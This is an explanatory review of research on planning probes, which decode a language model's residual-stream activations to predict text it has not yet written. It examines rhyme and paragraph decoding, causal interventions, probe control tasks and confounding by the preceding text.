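# Do decoded plans drive what language models write? The limits of planning probes on the residual stream

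## What a planning probe is and what it would mean for a plan to be used

A planning probe is a small decoder that uses only a language model's internal activations to predict text the model has not yet written. Researchers build these probes to find out how much of a line of verse or a paragraph is already represented in the model before the first word appears. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Parascopes* that such decoders could help people monitor a model before it produces an output. This would require more than an accurate probe, because a probe can find information that does not affect what the model goes on to write.

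### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. A program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, or takes the most likely one (greedy sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This procedure does not require the model to determine any later tokens in advance.

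Some texts nevertheless seem to require foresight. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studies rhyming couplets. Its prompts contain a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," which could be followed by "and hoped that dawn would end the night." A model could produce that second line in two ways. It could choose "night" at the line break and write towards it, or it could write without a target and, on reaching the last word, look back to "fright" to find a rhyme that fits. The finished couplet might be the same either way, so telling the two apart requires looking inside the model.

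Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, for each token position. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, each vector has 5,376 entries and passes through 62 layers. Each layer adds to it:

h(l+1, i) = h(l, i) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l, i) is the vector at position i after l layers. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer writes remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns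 the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An activation is the value of an internal vector, such as h(l, i), at one layer and position in one run.

Only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For position i, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including i, with the weights adding up to one. It then takes the weighted average of what it reads at those positions and adds a transformed copy to the stream at i:

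head output at i = W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V · h(l, j)

A(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head reads and how it writes the result. A(i, j) is zero when j comes after i, so within a run information moves between positions only from earlier to later.

Much of the argument about planning depends on the fact that, when the model computes the last word of the couplet, its attention heads can access every earlier position at once. They can take the rhyme from the vector at "fright", in the prompt, from the vector at the newline if heads in lower layers have already copied something about the rhyme there, or from both. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conjecture that in some of the models they steered, interfering at the newline has a weaker effect than one might expect because some information bypasses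 it, going directly from the last word of the first line to later positions.

A disturbance at the newline can also affect the second line through the text itself. Every token the program picks becomes input for the next step, so the disturbance can change the line's first word, and that word can change the rest, without any later position reading a plan. Even this indirect influence may fade quickly. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports an experiment in which steering at the newline affected the next token in open models but had no remaining effect at the rhyme, six words later.

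### What a linear probe measures

The simplest and most common probe is linear. It takes an activation h and computes

p = softmax(W h + b)

where W has one row for each possible answer and b is a list of offsets. Each answer's score is thus a weighted sum of the entries of h, and p gives the probe's probability for each answer. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(correct answer) over the training examples. The language model itself stays fixed throughout.

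A planning probe is defined by the label it learns to predict. Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, then removed the second line of each. They had the model under study write its own second lines and recorded its activations while it wrote. The label for each couplet was the last word of the line this model wrote, so the probe had to predict the model's own choice of rhyme rather than the one in the original couplet.

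Ma and Rui trained the probe on 1,000 couplets and kept 200 for testing. Gemma-3-27B has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, so a probe over the whole vocabulary has about 1.4 billion entries in W. A probe that large could do very well on 1,000 training couplets by memorising them. They therefore scored it on the held-out couplets, checking whether the right token was among its top five predictions and, separately, whether its prediction rhymed according to a pronouncing dictionary.

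A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. For ordinary text, Ma and Rui sampled passages from The Pile, a large public collection of writing, and trained probes to predict the token k places ahead. Their baseline was a unigram model, which uses only how common each token is. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did about as well as the baseline at every layer. In the couplets, the rhyme word also comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, but the newline probe did far better than the eight-ahead probe did on ordinary text, so the newline vector evidently contains some information about the rhyme.

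It is less clear how much that tells us about planning, because a unigram model doesn't use the first line, and anyone who has read "fright" can make a fair guess at "night". A stricter comparison would use a text-only baseline, which predicts from the same preceding text without the activations. *Conditional probing* (2021) develops a general way to measure what a representation adds beyond a baseline. Researchers call a property decodable from an activation when a probe predicts it better than some stated baseline does, so the strength of a decodability claim depends on the baseline.

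A planning probe can predict more than a single word. For example, Pochinkov and colleagues fit a linear map from the residual stream at a paragraph break to a vector that represents the whole next paragraph.

### Presence, use and quality

Discussions of planning often conflate three questions: whether the activations contain information about future text, whether the model uses that information to determine what it writes, and whether using it makes the text better.

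*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding's paper in the philosophy of cognitive science, offers a useful way to distinguish the information that activations carry from the information that the model uses. Harding divides the network at a chosen activation h. The upstream part produces h from the input, and the downstream part turns h into the output. A task is a set of inputs together with a "goodness measure" on outputs. For activations to genuinely represent a property, Harding requires, among other conditions, that they carry information about it and that the system use this information to perform the task. Probes give evidence about the first condition. They leave the second open, because a probe is a new downstream part built by the researcher, and the model's own downstream part may work quite differently.

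The residual stream can contain information that the model doesn't use. For example, attention heads at the newline of a couplet may routinely attend strongly to the rhyme word and so add information about it to the stream. The newline vector would then encode the rhyme even if no later computation used it. Ma and Rui raise this possibility about their own probe results.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from a much simpler task. In a well-formed bracket sequence, each closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, known as the top of the stack. Probes could decode nesting depth, a measure of distance, and the top of the stack from the transformers. Removing the parts of the residual stream that the probes associated with depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but cutting the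 attention link to the top of the stack made performance collapse. The probe results alone could not have shown which of the three quantities mattered.

Whether a model uses a plan is also a separate question from whether the plan improves the text. Suppose an intervention at the newline makes a model end its line with "light" instead of "night". The model used the information at the newline, but the new couplet may be just as good as the old one. This distinction is easy to miss in rhyming, because a model that loses its information about the rhyme also fails at the task. Essays and advice have no such simple measure of success. Information about the coming topic might control what a paragraph is about without affecting whether it is correct or coherent.

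Preparing for later words may not help much in ordinary prose, at least in small models. *Distillation of Do language models plan for future tokens*, a summary of work by Wu, Morris and Levine, describes an experiment in which GPT-2, an early language model, performed similarly whether it was trained normally or with a method that blocks deliberate preparation for later tokens.

### Changing an activation and measuring the effect

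To say that a model uses a piece of information is to make a causal claim, and the natural test is to change the information and see what happens to the output. The notation comes from the theory of causality, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, set out how it applies to transformers. The expression do(h := h') means that the experimenter discards the value h that the model computed, puts h' in its place and lets everything downstream run as usual. For a prompt x and some measured outcome Y, the causal effect is

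effect = Y(x | do(h := h')) − Y(x)

Y might be the logit of a particular word, or the share of sampled completions that rhyme with "fear". If 3 completions in 100 rhyme with "fear" when the model runs normally and 60 in 100 do so after the change, the effect is 57 percentage points. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Neural networks are in one respect well suited to intervention experiments. As McGrath and colleagues point out, the experimenter knows the system's complete causal structure, can read every variable and can repeat an intervention at will, which is almost never possible outside a computer. But the variables have no obvious meaning, so an experimenter who knows exactly which numbers changed may still be wrong about what information changed with them.

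A model *causally uses* the rhyme information in the newline vector only if changing that information changes the output in the predicted way. For example, if the experimenter inserts a newline vector from a run whose first line ended in "fear", the second line should tend to end in a word like "appear". A large effect alone is not enough. Replacing the vector with zeros could well alter the second line, but so could many other kinds of damage, so the change would be little evidence that the model uses the rhyme information.

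McGrath and colleagues note that within a single run, an activation has a direct path to the output only at its own position, and must pass through at least one attention head to affect the output at any other. A plan stored at the newline can therefore affect a word eight tokens later only if some later head reads it or if it influences the words in between.

Three kinds of intervention recur in the literature, and they differ in the choice of h'. Activation patching takes h' from the same place in another run, called the donor. Steering sets h' = h + αv, adding a chosen vector v with strength α. Erasure removes the part of h that carries a given property. For a probe with a single direction w, this means setting h' = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

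### Where the question stands

Pochinkov and colleagues say that a model plans at the scale of a paragraph if information about the paragraph's content can be decoded before the model generates it. This definition does not require the model to use that information, and it can be tested without any theory of the mechanism. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe might infer from correlations a plan that is not there, and that a failed probe would not show that no plan exists. They also leave open, as a limitation of their work, how far the signals they found are "strictly causal to model performance".

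*ParaScopes*, a LessWrong post about the same project, is more cautious. It calls the evidence for explicit planning weak in the 3-billion-parameter model it studied, and finds better support for what it terms implicit steering. A model that steers explicitly has some internal representation of where the text should end up, and should still head there after a disturbance. If the steering is implicit, the model follows well-learned steps from one state to the next, so a disturbance may send it somewhere else. Decoding undisturbed runs therefore cannot tell the two apart.

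Later work gives more reason to distinguish a plan's presence from its use. Ma and Rui tested fourteen models from three families. In all three families, the probe signal at the newline grew stronger with model size, but patching the newline substantially redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from the premise that decodability alone does not establish use. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend treating probe results as hypotheses to test with causal experiments. Such experiments now exist for rhyme, but Ma and Rui list prose among the tasks to which their method has yet to be extended.

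## Decoding the next paragraph from a single token

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how well a single activation predicts tokens beyond the next one. When GPT-J-6B reads "Madison Square Garden is located in", its activation at "in" has to support the prediction "New", but it might already contain information about "York" too. In their best method, they trained a ten-token prompt to draw out this information, then copied the activation into a separate run of GPT-J at the end of that prompt. This predicted the token after next correctly about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a bigram model, which uses only counts of adjacent tokens. Accuracy for the token after next peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked in the last. The 48% is somewhat inflated because Pal and colleagues gave the separate run the true next token and tested only at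 positions where GPT-J had predicted that token correctly.

Pochinkov and colleagues moved from decoding tokens to decoding paragraphs. Under their Planning Decodability Hypothesis, decodable content is enough to count as planning. They call a decoder a ParaScope if it reconstructs the next paragraph from the residual stream better than chance. Their definition of planning sets a deliberately low bar, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) rejects it because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that merely counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

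The test required text that the model had written itself. Gemma 2 27B turned excerpts from an educational web corpus into writing prompts that each specified a type of document, a title, some topics to cover and a length. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, then answered up to a million of these prompts, producing roughly ten million paragraphs. The decoders use only the activations at the "\n\n" token between two paragraphs, the last token the model processes before it picks the first word of the next paragraph.

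### Two ways to decode the newline

The Continuation ParaScope uses the model as its own decoder. Pochinkov and colleagues record the residual stream at "\n\n" in every layer of the original run. They then start a new run containing only a start-of-text marker followed by "\n\n", replace the newline's vector at each layer with the recorded one, and let the model generate up to 128 tokens.

The copied vectors affect the new text in two ways. The last layer's vector produces the logits for the first token, so the model chooses that token from the same probabilities as in the original run. From the second token on, attention heads at the new positions can read the copied vector at the newline for their own layer. The method needs no training, but if the model fails to write about the right subject, the vectors may still have contained that subject in a form the model could not use without the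 rest of the document.

The other decoder, the TAE ParaScope (for "text autoencoder"), does need training. It computes

ŝ = W z + b

where z collects the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks at "\n\n" in the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers, each entry rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The result ŝ is a guess at the embedding of the next paragraph, a vector of 1,024 numbers that represents the whole text. Pochinkov and colleagues fitted W and b on 100,000 examples. A larger probe with a hidden layer did not do appreciably better, so the result does not seem to depend on a powerful probe.

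To turn ŝ into readable text, they used SONAR, which Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) developed for translation between 200 languages. Its encoder compresses a sentence into one vector, and its decoder writes the sentence out again, in the same language or another, from that vector alone. Duquenne and colleagues caution that because the decoder is itself a language model, it can add information that the vector does not contain.

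In one example from Pochinkov and colleagues, Llama had written about the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto. The TAE ParaScope produced a paragraph about a "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne and its 35th anniversary. This matches the original's genre and subject, but most of the details are wrong. The Continuation ParaScope produced a form letter about a conference, with placeholders for the year, date, location and field.

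### Baselines and scores

To put the decoders on a scale, Pochinkov and colleagues compared them with four other ways of producing a paragraph:

- **Blank context.** The model writes after the start marker and "\n\n" alone, with nothing copied in. This gives the score for chance.
- **Revealed tokens.** The model gets the same blank context plus the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the real paragraph. They left out paragraphs in which this would expose more than half the text.
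- **Regeneration.** The model gets the full preceding text and writes the paragraph again. Because it samples its tokens, the new version differs somewhat from the old.
- **Auto-decoding.** SONAR encodes the real paragraph and decodes it again, which shows how much the embedding itself loses.

They scored each result against the original paragraph in two ways. First, a separate embedding model turned the two texts into vectors a and b, and the score was their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Second, GPT-4o-mini graded each pair on a rubric. The "related subject" column below counts pairs whose subjects are at least as close as neighbouring fields, such as history and archaeology. The last two columns count pairs that share at least basic details, and pairs that share details with some supporting facts.

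| Method | Cosine similarity | Related subject | Basic details | Supported details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank context | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| Five revealed tokens | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| TAE ParaScope | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |

Auto-decoding reached a similarity of 0.94, so the SONAR embedding is not what limits the TAE ParaScope. The TAE ParaScope recovers the subject more often than the baseline given ten revealed tokens does (51%), but it almost never gets supported details right. The Continuation ParaScope misses the subject more often but is more specific when it gets the subject right, and neither method performs nearly as well as regeneration.

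These scores are compatible with Ma and Rui's result that linear probes on ordinary text predict the token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies do, because a paragraph's subject can be predictable even when its eighth token is not.

Pochinkov and colleagues summarise their result as decoding information equivalent to five or more tokens of future text, but this equivalence depends partly on the measure. With a different embedding model, the TAE ParaScope scored 0.51, above the 0.44 for five revealed tokens, but the Continuation ParaScope scored 0.33.

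A bigger difficulty is that the revealed-token baseline has no access to the earlier text, while the model computed the newline's activations from all of it. Suppose the document is an article on student loans. A decoder that recovered only the current subject would guess "student loans" every time and would usually be right. A model that saw only five tokens, such as "In the meantime, the", would do much worse. The TAE ParaScope could therefore beat this baseline without any information specific to the next paragraph.

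### What the preceding text already gives away

A text-only baseline would address this, but Pochinkov and colleagues do not include a suitable one. Regeneration starts from the text alone, but it runs the model under study and so recomputes the activations in question. The model computes its activations from the preceding text, so that text determines what they contain. The comparison should therefore test whether a simple decoder predicts the next paragraph better from the activations than from some other representation of the same text.

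*Using Base-LCM to Monitor LLMs*, a LessWrong post, gives a rough idea of how much of a model's later output can be predicted from the text alone. Its predictors receive only SONAR embeddings of the prompt and any earlier paragraphs, and predict the embeddings of the paragraphs Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote afterwards. From the prompt alone, a small predictor reached an average cosine similarity of 0.53 across all later paragraphs. The similarity was 0.78 for the first paragraph, largely because that paragraph is often a title already given in the prompt. These similarities are between SONAR vectors, so they are not directly comparable with the TAE ParaScope's 0.55, but they make it likely that a good part of what a ParaScope recovers can be inferred from the prompt.

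*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions of later story events from a model's activations with predictions from text embeddings. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the outside world. At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the labels of later events from the writing model's activations. Other probes, fitted in the same way, made the same predictions from text embeddings of the story up to that point.

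In all four models, probes on the activations predicted the next event better than both main text predictors. They beat the better one by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a probe ranks true cases above false ones. For events further ahead, the activations never significantly beat both text predictors, although the probes still did better than simple base rates at least four events ahead. Without the text predictors for comparison, that result could have been mistaken for evidence that the models plan four events ahead. Jung and colleagues note that a better text predictor might close the remaining gap too. Event types are also much coarser than the content of a paragraph, so the study doesn't show how well a ParaScope would do in the same comparison. It does suggest that activations have at most a modest advantage over text, and only for what comes immediately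 next.

The same issue affects the attempt to decode whole documents. Pochinkov and colleagues used a larger Llama model to summarise each output as a short outline, then trained a linear map to predict the outline's SONAR embedding from the newline after the prompt. GPT-4o-mini rated the decoded outlines as matching the original's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, and as sharing even minimal detail in only 24%. One outline about the discovery of *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, was decoded as "small-scale dinosaurs" and experiments at the University of Leeds. Since the prompts name a title and the topics to cover, decoding the general subject straight after the prompt requires little more than the model having processed the prompt.

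The weak detail is harder to interpret. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model either does not plan at this scale or does so in a form that a linear map cannot decode. A third possibility is that SONAR, which was built for sentences, represents bulleted outlines badly. Auto-decoding the original outlines would be a simple way to check this.

### Which layers and which tokens

Pochinkov and colleagues also investigated where in the network the information sits. They asked a model for one paragraph about cleaning a house and a second about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. Then they built hybrid states for the Continuation ParaScope, taking the newline's vectors up to layer K from the kidney run and the rest from the truck run, or the reverse. By moving K through the network, they could see which layers decide the subject. (The procedure is a simple relative of causal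 scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about a network by swapping activations.)

Swapping layers up to layer 25 of 42 changed the similarity to the two reference paragraphs by less than 0.05. Swapping layers 25 to 35 changed it by 0.15 to 0.25, and the final layer added about 0.1. The paper concludes from this that planning information is concentrated between 60% and 80% of the way through the model.

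The number 42 almost certainly means that the layer result describes Gemma-2-9B, which Pochinkov and colleagues used for their token-by-token analysis. The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) lists 42 layers for that model, whereas the paper's primary model, Llama-3.2-3B, has 28 according to the paper's appendix. The result therefore does not show where the decoded information sits in the Llama model that produced the main scores. It also comes from a single pair of subjects, scored by the best match among 64 samples. Using the best match is suitable for testing whether the information is available at all, but it overstates how reliably the model would act on it.

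They applied the Continuation ParaScope at each of the ten positions before and after the paragraph break, again with prompts that ask for two paragraphs on different subjects. Averaged over 20 pairs of subjects, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the newline and 0.65 after it. They took this to suggest that Gemma-2-9B is fairly myopic and plans a paragraph only when it reaches the newline.

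The method would give much the same result even if the plan had existed earlier. A Continuation ParaScope makes the model continue from the copied state, and if that state comes from the middle of a paragraph on blockchain, the model would probably write more about blockchain. The state could contain information about the following paragraph that doesn't show up in the next 128 tokens. A probe trained to predict the second paragraph would be better at finding that information.

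Pochinkov and colleagues also tested the effect of the newline itself by replacing tokens near the break with "\n\n" and decoding the state at the inserted newline. When the newline was inserted five tokens before the real break, the decoded text's similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, compared with 0.12 for ordinary tokens before the break. The effect varied widely from token to token, and they do not think that a newline triggers planning in general. Still, the simplest explanation for the average is that Gemma-2-9B retrieves the next subject from the user's prompt when it processes a paragraph break. That would put the subject into the newline's residual stream whether or not the model had prepared anything beforehand.

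### How the first token gives away the subject

The layer analysis shows a jump at the final layer because that layer's vector fixes the probabilities for the first token. A paragraph on polycystic kidney disease may well open with the word "Polycystic", and after that word the model can continue sensibly without using anything else from the newline. A successful copy may therefore show only that the vector encoded a prediction of the next token, as the final-layer vector does in every language model.

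*Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, lets us estimate the size of this leak. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that copying the final layer amounts to giving the model the next token. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 20 pairs of subjects and measured cosine distance from the original paragraph, where lower is closer. The mean distance was 0.973 in a blank context, 0.616 with one token revealed, 0.303 with two, and 0.214 with the newline state copied in. One token closes nearly half of the gap between the blank context and the copied state, and two tokens close 88% of it.

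The copied state determines only the first token, so its advantage over one revealed token (0.214 against 0.616) does reflect information beyond that token. But this information may not amount to much of a plan. In informal trials with longer subjects, a paragraph on "alternative energy storage" was decoded three times as a paragraph on alternative energy sources, with no mention of storage. The state had apparently carried over only the start of the subject's name.

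For one pair of subjects in Gemma-2-9B, the layer analysis offers better evidence that the newline's state has a causal effect on the paragraph that does not run through the first token. Moving K from layer 25 to layer 35 leaves the final layer's vector unchanged, so the probabilities for the first token also stay the same. The change of 0.15 to 0.25 must therefore come from attention heads at later positions reading the newline's middle layers.

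The same leak could affect the TAE ParaScope, though for a different reason. Its input includes the last layers, where the next token is easiest to decode, so the linear map can learn which first tokens go with which subjects. The scoring may add to the effect because, as Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge, embedding models tend to give extra weight to the opening of a text. Comparing paragraphs that begin with the same word would remove most of the problem.

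### Reading the newline when the prompt is still there

If all these problems were solved, and the copied state reliably made the model write the right paragraph in a blank context, this would be causal evidence, which a trained probe cannot provide. But it would only show what the state does in that blank context.

In that run, a head at a later position can attend only to the start marker, the newline and whatever the model has written since, so it can get the subject only from the newline. In the original run, the same head can also attend to the prompt, which states the subject, and to every earlier paragraph, so it may give the newline almost no weight. The experiment shows that the model can take the subject from the newline when no other source is available, but not whether it does so when it can also attend to the prompt.

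One observation supports the idea that later tokens get the paragraph's subject from the newline. Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) found that around a change of subject, Gemma-2-9B attends almost exclusively to tokens in the current paragraph. If later tokens rarely attend to anything before the break, they have fewer chances to get the subject from the prompt. But this measurement sums attention over all heads and averages it across layers and texts, so a few heads that attend to the instruction would barely affect it. Once the first words of the new paragraph are written, later words could also get the subject from them instead of the newline.

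In a contrary example from the ParaScopes paper, Llama had written a closing paragraph that began "Understanding your migraine triggers". From the residual stream at the newline before it, the TAE ParaScope recovered a paragraph about managing migraine. The Continuation ParaScope, using the same residual stream, also began with "Understanding" but continued with the importance of sleep. The newline evidently contained enough information about migraine for a linear map to recover, but the model did not write about migraine when given only that state. In the original run, it could also draw on the rest of the article, which may well be where the word "migraine" came from.

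## Why a successful probe does not show that a plan is used

In the migraine example, a linear map recovered the next paragraph's subject from the newline, but the model may have taken that subject from elsewhere in the article. A probe can also succeed for other reasons unrelated to whether the model uses the plan, and a control for one of these reasons usually does not address the others.

### When the probe does the work

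A probe is a trained model, so it may compute the answer instead of reading it from the activations. Suppose the newline vector of a couplet encodes only that the first line ended in "fright". A large enough probe could learn from its training couplets that the line after "fright" often ends in "night". It would then predict the rhyme correctly even if the language model had not yet computed one.

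Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of this a probe can do. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 grammatical labels. The activations came from ELMo, an early language model. To build a control task, they drew a random label for every word in the vocabulary. If "dog" draws label 17, then 17 is the right answer for "dog" wherever it appears. Nothing in ELMo corresponds to these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They then defined

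selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost anything that depends on a word's identity, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word.

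*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probing needs controls but objects to this one, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. The best model for such a task is one that only memorises, so the task is a poor match for anything in language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Because this measure also accounts for the probe's complexity, a complicated probe scores worse than a simple one with the same accuracy.

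Planning probes need a different control task from Hewitt and Liang's, which assigns labels according to the word at the probed position. A planning probe is applied at the same token, a line break, in every example, so all examples would get the same control label and any probe would score 100%. The control labels have to depend instead on whatever else the probe might exploit.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solves a similar problem for chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from the chain will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how far along the chain a state lies. One of its controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control,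 with an AUROC that was higher by 0.28 on average for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For couplets, a comparable control would pair each word that ends a first line with a random target word. A probe that learned these pairs nearly as well as real rhymes might be memorising both.

### The preceding text as a common cause

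Even if the newline activation h contains the information and the probe adds none of its own, h may predict the text that follows, y, without influencing it. The model computes h from the preceding text x, and it can also use x directly when it writes y. Statisticians call x a common cause, or confounder.

The usual remedy is to hold the confounder fixed, but with recorded runs this cannot work. The same text produces the same activation every time, so once x is fixed, h has only one value and there is no variation left to compare with y. In the notation of information theory,

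I(h; y | x) = 0

whether or not the model uses h. To learn anything about use, an experimenter has to give h a value that x would not have produced, which is what do(h := h') means.

Suppose a model writes documents of two paragraphs, and the prompt asks for the second to be about topic A or topic B, each in half of the cases. At the newline between the paragraphs, an attention head copies the topic from the prompt, but heads at later positions take the topic only from the prompt. A probe on the newline state predicts the second paragraph's topic with 100% accuracy. If an experimenter takes runs with prompt A and replaces the newline state with one from a run with prompt B, every second paragraph is still about A, so the replacement has no effect on the topic.

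In the second version, 30% of outputs depend on the newline state and the other 70% still depend on the prompt. In undisturbed runs the prompt and the newline agree, so the model writes the same documents as before and the probe still scores 100%. After the swap, however, 30% of the paragraphs change from A to B. If q is the share of outputs that depend on the newline,

probe accuracy = 1

P(topic B | prompt A, newline state from B) = q

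| Share depending on the newline (q) | Probe accuracy | Paragraphs that change topic after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

More data from undisturbed runs would not help, because every version of the model produces the same data. A less reliable model would not help either. Suppose the model writes about the other topic in 10% of outputs, whichever source it uses. Probe accuracy then falls to 90% for every q. With q at 30%, the share of B paragraphs after the swap is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. The undisturbed rate was 10%, so the effect is 24 percentage points, and reporting only the 34% would overstate it.

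The 30% figure is also an average. The newline might always decide the topic for 30% of prompts and never for the others, or it might have a 30% chance of deciding it on every prompt. Repeating the swap many times on the same prompt would distinguish the two.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains a real example of a common cause. Its probes predict the total length of a chain of thought from the first few tokens. In one task, Parity, the model must decide whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The predictions tracked the actual length closely, but the probe could achieve this without detecting a plan. The model works through the digits one at a time, so a longer input leads to longer reasoning, and the probe needs only the length of the input. The predictions were much less reliable in another task, Cycle, where the length of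 the reasoning depends on the distance between two points in a graph, which the probe can't infer from the input's length.

A text-only baseline given the length of the input would have exposed the shortcut, much as text embeddings did for distant story events. But beating such a baseline does not show that the model uses the plan either. If the toy prompt hid the topic in a riddle too hard for the baseline, the model could solve it at the end of the prompt and copy the solution to the newline, but later read it from the end of the prompt. The probe would easily beat the baseline, and the swap would still have no effect. Conversely, if the prompt names the topic openly, the baseline matches the probe even when the model relies entirely on the newline.

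### Information without a function

In the first version of the toy model, the copy at the newline has no function. The rhyme at a couplet's newline could be a similar by-product, left there by heads that attend to "fright" for another purpose. Barez and colleagues call such remains of earlier processing "leftover" information.

One way to look for information at the newline that later positions don't use is to check whether later attention heads can pick it up. A later head responds to the newline's vector through its value matrix W_V, which determines what it copies, and its key matrix, which helps determine how strongly it attends. If both matrices map the probe's direction to almost zero, that direction has almost no direct effect on the head. This test isn't conclusive, because higher layers at the newline could first move the information into another direction. Cutting the attention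 from later positions to the newline is more decisive, but it also removes everything else those positions get from the newline.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that their task does not require. They trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Every main verb in the training pairs was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then probed the encoders for tense on separate sentences. For one recurrent encoder, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same encoder trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The results were similar for the grammatical number of subjects and objects.

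Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of encoder on ordinary pairs but started from random embeddings, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82% to 61%. They also built synthetic tasks in which a property was purely random noise, and probes could still decode it from the encoders with accuracy well above chance.

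These encoders were small and had a single narrow task. A language model has to predict every kind of text, so almost any property is useful to it somewhere. It may also compute that property in texts where the property isn't useful. For example, a model that has learned to prepare rhymes for poems might also represent the sound of the last word in each line of a shopping list.

A similar control would use prompts where planning could not help, such as requests to copy a given passage word for word. If a probe predicted the next paragraph just as well on these prompts, its accuracy elsewhere would be poor evidence of planning.

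### Decoded futures that the model does not write

A probe can also find information about text the model never writes. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each prompt lists the connections between numbered nodes in random order, and the model writes a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Every graph contains two correct paths and one decoy that shares no nodes with them. The model writes one of the correct paths, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues asked whether its activations on the prompt also contain information about the other.

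They did not train a probe to predict the paths. Instead, an autoencoder compressed all the activations on the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, Z_A, and a second autoencoder turned each path into a code, Z_B. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the mutual information

I(Z_A; Z_B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

which is zero when the codes are independent. Because the size of this number depends on the compression, they interpret only comparisons. On graphs with four-node paths, the activations had 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. With six-node paths the ratio was 1.45. For models trained to predict several tokens at once, the ratios were 6.3 and 1.8.

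The activations therefore contain information about valid continuations that the model does not write. These continuations may have influenced its choice, if it compares options before committing to one, but mutual information cannot show whether they did. The method avoids the problem of a probe that learns the task itself, but it does not remove the common cause, because the list of connections determines both the activations and the two correct paths.

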